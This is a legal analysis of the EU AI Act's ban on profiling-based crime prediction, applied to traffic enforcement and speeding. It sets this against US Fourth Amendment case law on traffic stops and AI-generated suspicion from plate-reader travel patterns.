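Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited using an AI system to assess a person's risk of committing a criminal offence based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble lists place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car among these characteristics. In guidelines published that month, the European Commission gave the example of a police system that predicts crimes such as terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status, and presumed it unlawful. The traffic authority's hypothetical model uses three of those five features. The model's fourth feature, the pattern of journeys, also counts as profiling, because the legal definition includes analysing a person's location and movements.

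"Solely" refers to the basis of the prediction, so an officer's approval does not make a forbidden score lawful. The ban does not apply if the system supports a human assessment that already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. In one of the Commission's examples, police already suspect two people of planning an armed robbery, because they have discussed buying weapons online, before software analyses number-plate records of their cars. In a stop like Schott's, by contrast, the travel pattern was itself the reason for suspicion.

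The word "solely" also creates a loophole, since a developer could add one more feature and claim that the prediction no longer rests on profiling alone. To prevent this, the guidelines require any additional element to be "real, substantial and meaningful". Past offences are a difficult case because a conviction is a verifiable fact but doesn't link the person to a new offence. According to the Commission, the ban doesn't cover several tools used on people already in the justice system, including one that uses criminal history, age, income and employment to help a judge decide on detention before trial.

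OxRec, the Dutch probation tool, would probably escape the ban for the same reason. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that the probation service used it around 44,000 times a year. Inspectors found that a quarter of its results were wrong, which at that rate of use would be about 11,000 faulty assessments a year. The ban targets predictions about people with no established link to a crime and does little about bad predictions for everyone else.

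The Act classes many of those other systems as "high-risk", which means they must meet requirements such as human oversight by trained staff. As of December 2026, the ban is in force but these requirements do not yet apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, a law adopted in 2026 postponed them for systems like these until 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Breaking the ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, the Future of Privacy Forum notes, but each country decides how far its own public authorities can be fined.

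The ban also does not cover place-based forecasts. But if a system uses a neighbourhood's risk to score someone who lives there, the Commission treats that as a prediction about a person.

### Whether speeding is a crime

Most speeding enforcement may be outside the ban too, because the ban applies only to criminal offences. The Commission's guidelines say that an authority may use AI to assess who will commit administrative offences, such as petty traffic offences. The Commission reasons that prosecuting such offences intrudes less on people's rights.

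Countries classify speeding differently. In Germany and the Czech Republic, ordinary speeding is an administrative offence. France treats it as a minor criminal offence. In the Netherlands, a driver who exceeds the limit by up to about 30 km/h usually gets an administrative fine, and faster driving is a criminal matter. If the ban depended on how each country classifies the offence, a model that scored drivers by age, address and type of car could be banned in France but not in Germany.

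But an offence may count as criminal even if national law calls it something else. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), a driver who hit a parked car was fined 60 marks for what German law called a regulatory offence. He had to pay for his interpreter, who would have been free in a criminal case. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that the offence was criminal for the purposes of the right to a fair trial. Its reasons, which also apply to a speeding fine, were that the rule applied to all road users, the fine was meant to punish and deter, and a state could not remove the protections of a criminal trial by renaming the offence.

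The EU's own court used similar reasoning in 2021 in a case about Latvian penalty points for traffic offences. Latvia classified the offences as administrative, but the court treated them as criminal under the GDPR's rules on data about offences. The Commission's guidelines acknowledge that "criminal offence" has an independent meaning in EU law and that a country's label is not conclusive. That position is hard to reconcile with their example of petty traffic offences.

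There is a good argument for the broader reading. The Act's preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, which after *Öztürk* also protects a driver accused of a regulatory offence. But the human rights court accepted in *Jussila v. Finland* (2006) that the guarantees of a criminal trial need not apply in full to minor penalties, so judges could decide that the ban was meant for more serious offences. The guidelines do not settle the question because, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, they are not binding. Until the EU's court rules on it, a traffic authority that relied on the Commission's example would be taking a risk.

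The Future of Privacy Forum writes that a system outside the ban will still count as high-risk. This is doubtful for speeding, because the Act defines law enforcement in terms of criminal offences, so a model for administrative offences could fall outside both the ban and the high-risk category. A separate ban on social scoring might still apply if the authority penalised drivers using unrelated information such as their debts. The GDPR would also give a driver the rights recognised in the credit cases if the score led to a serious decision, such as taking away her licence. None of this affects speed cameras or licence points, because the Act does not treat a rule written entirely by people as AI.

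### Traffic stops in American law

No federal law in the United States resembles Article 5(1)(d). The main limit on stops is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Since *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), an officer who stops someone on suspicion has needed "specific and articulable facts", not just a hunch. In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), the Supreme Court applied this to cars and ruled that police may not stop drivers at random to check their licences.

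The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's score can supply reasonable suspicion by itself. The closest case is *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), in which a deputy looked up a pickup truck's number plate, learned that the owner's licence had been revoked, and stopped the truck on the assumption that the owner was driving. The Court upheld the stop by eight votes to one, since owners often drive their own cars and the deputy had seen nothing to suggest that someone else was driving. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the reasoning could lead to stops based on demographic profiles. But the deputy knew that this particular owner's licence had been revoked, which made it an offence for the owner to drive, whereas a score based on age and postcode includes no such fact.

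Police seldom have to defend a score in court, because of *Whren v. United States* (1996). Plainclothes officers in Washington became suspicious of a truck that waited more than 20 seconds at a stop sign. They stopped it after it turned without signalling and drove off fast, and they saw crack cocaine inside. The defendants argued that the traffic offence was only a pretext for a drug search. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a stop is reasonable under the Fourth Amendment if the officer has probable cause to believe that the driver broke a traffic rule, whatever the officer's real motive. A driver who alleges racial bias must instead bring a claim under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and such claims generally require proof of intent to discriminate.

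Dindial and Berkowitz (2025), of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argue that courts have in this way greatly weakened drivers' protection. The effect is particularly strong for scoring, because almost everyone breaks some traffic rule on a long journey, and an officer with an algorithm's tip need only follow the car until the driver does. The prosecution can then justify the stop by a violation such as a broken tail light, and the judge never has to consider whether the tip was reliable. In the United States the tip can remain unknown to the driver, the judge and sometimes the prosecutor, whereas a driver in Europe may at least have a right to an explanation of an automated decision.

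*Whren* has limits. It did not help Bexar County in Schott's case, where the jury had evidence that he had committed no traffic violation. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that police may not prolong a finished traffic stop to bring in a drug dog without separate grounds for suspicion. States can also give drivers more protection, and Washington State's highest court held in 1999 that the state constitution forbids pretext stops. But a driver usually has to sue to benefit from any of these rules. Schott's lawsuit alleged that when he complained to the sheriff's office, its staff told him to sue, according to Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026).

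### Suspicion generated by software

In autumn 2026 critics of these stops shifted their focus from how police use plate records to how suspicion begins. In *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*, written for the ACLU, Stanley (2026) distinguishes using such records to investigate a suspect from using them to create suspicion of someone nobody suspected. The technology company Flock Safety has advertised software for the second use, which alerts police to unusual travel patterns and to cars that often appear together. In *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*, Greenwood (2026) points out that plate readers also have legitimate uses, such as finding stolen cars. The law can fairly easily separate stolen-car matches from alerts about travel patterns. A match with a list of stolen cars is a fact about one car that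 an officer can state and a court can check, and the EU's exception for verifiable facts makes a similar distinction.

*'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) cites an officer's testimony in Oregon that an immigration raid began with a lead from ELITE, a program that gives a confidence score for whether a target lives at an address. The officer did not know what data the program's recommendations came from. An officer in that position can offer only the program's result and no articulable facts. Laperruque wants policymakers to act before this becomes normal practice.

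American courts have long let officers draw on profiles, and a defender of predictive enforcement could cite this as precedent. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld the stop of an air traveller who had paid $2,100 in cash for his tickets and flown from Honolulu to Miami for only 48 hours, although these facts matched a profile of drug couriers. But the agents could list the facts, and the judges could decide whether together they justified suspicion. A score alone would not meet that standard, but software could if it reported the facts behind each flag and police disclosed them.

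Judges may also restrict the data before they rule on the predictions. In October 2026 a federal judge held that a warrantless search of Flock's records had violated a driver's Fourth Amendment rights (Reason, *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights*, 2026). If other courts follow, police will need a warrant to reconstruct someone's journeys. A warrant requires evidence against a particular person, which police don't yet have when they use software to search everyone's journeys for suspicious ones.

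One driver in Stanley's article did get an explanation. Grace Knowles, who was on a road trip from Virginia, says an officer stopped her on the way to Florida in September 2025, supposedly for staying too long in the left lane. He asked for proof that she had been in New Orleans, and she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum she had visited. He told her only then that her plate had shown suspicious travel patterns, and that he had thought she was lying about New Orleans because no camera had recorded her there. When she produced the pamphlet, which she happened to have kept, she didn't know that a gap in the records had counted against her.
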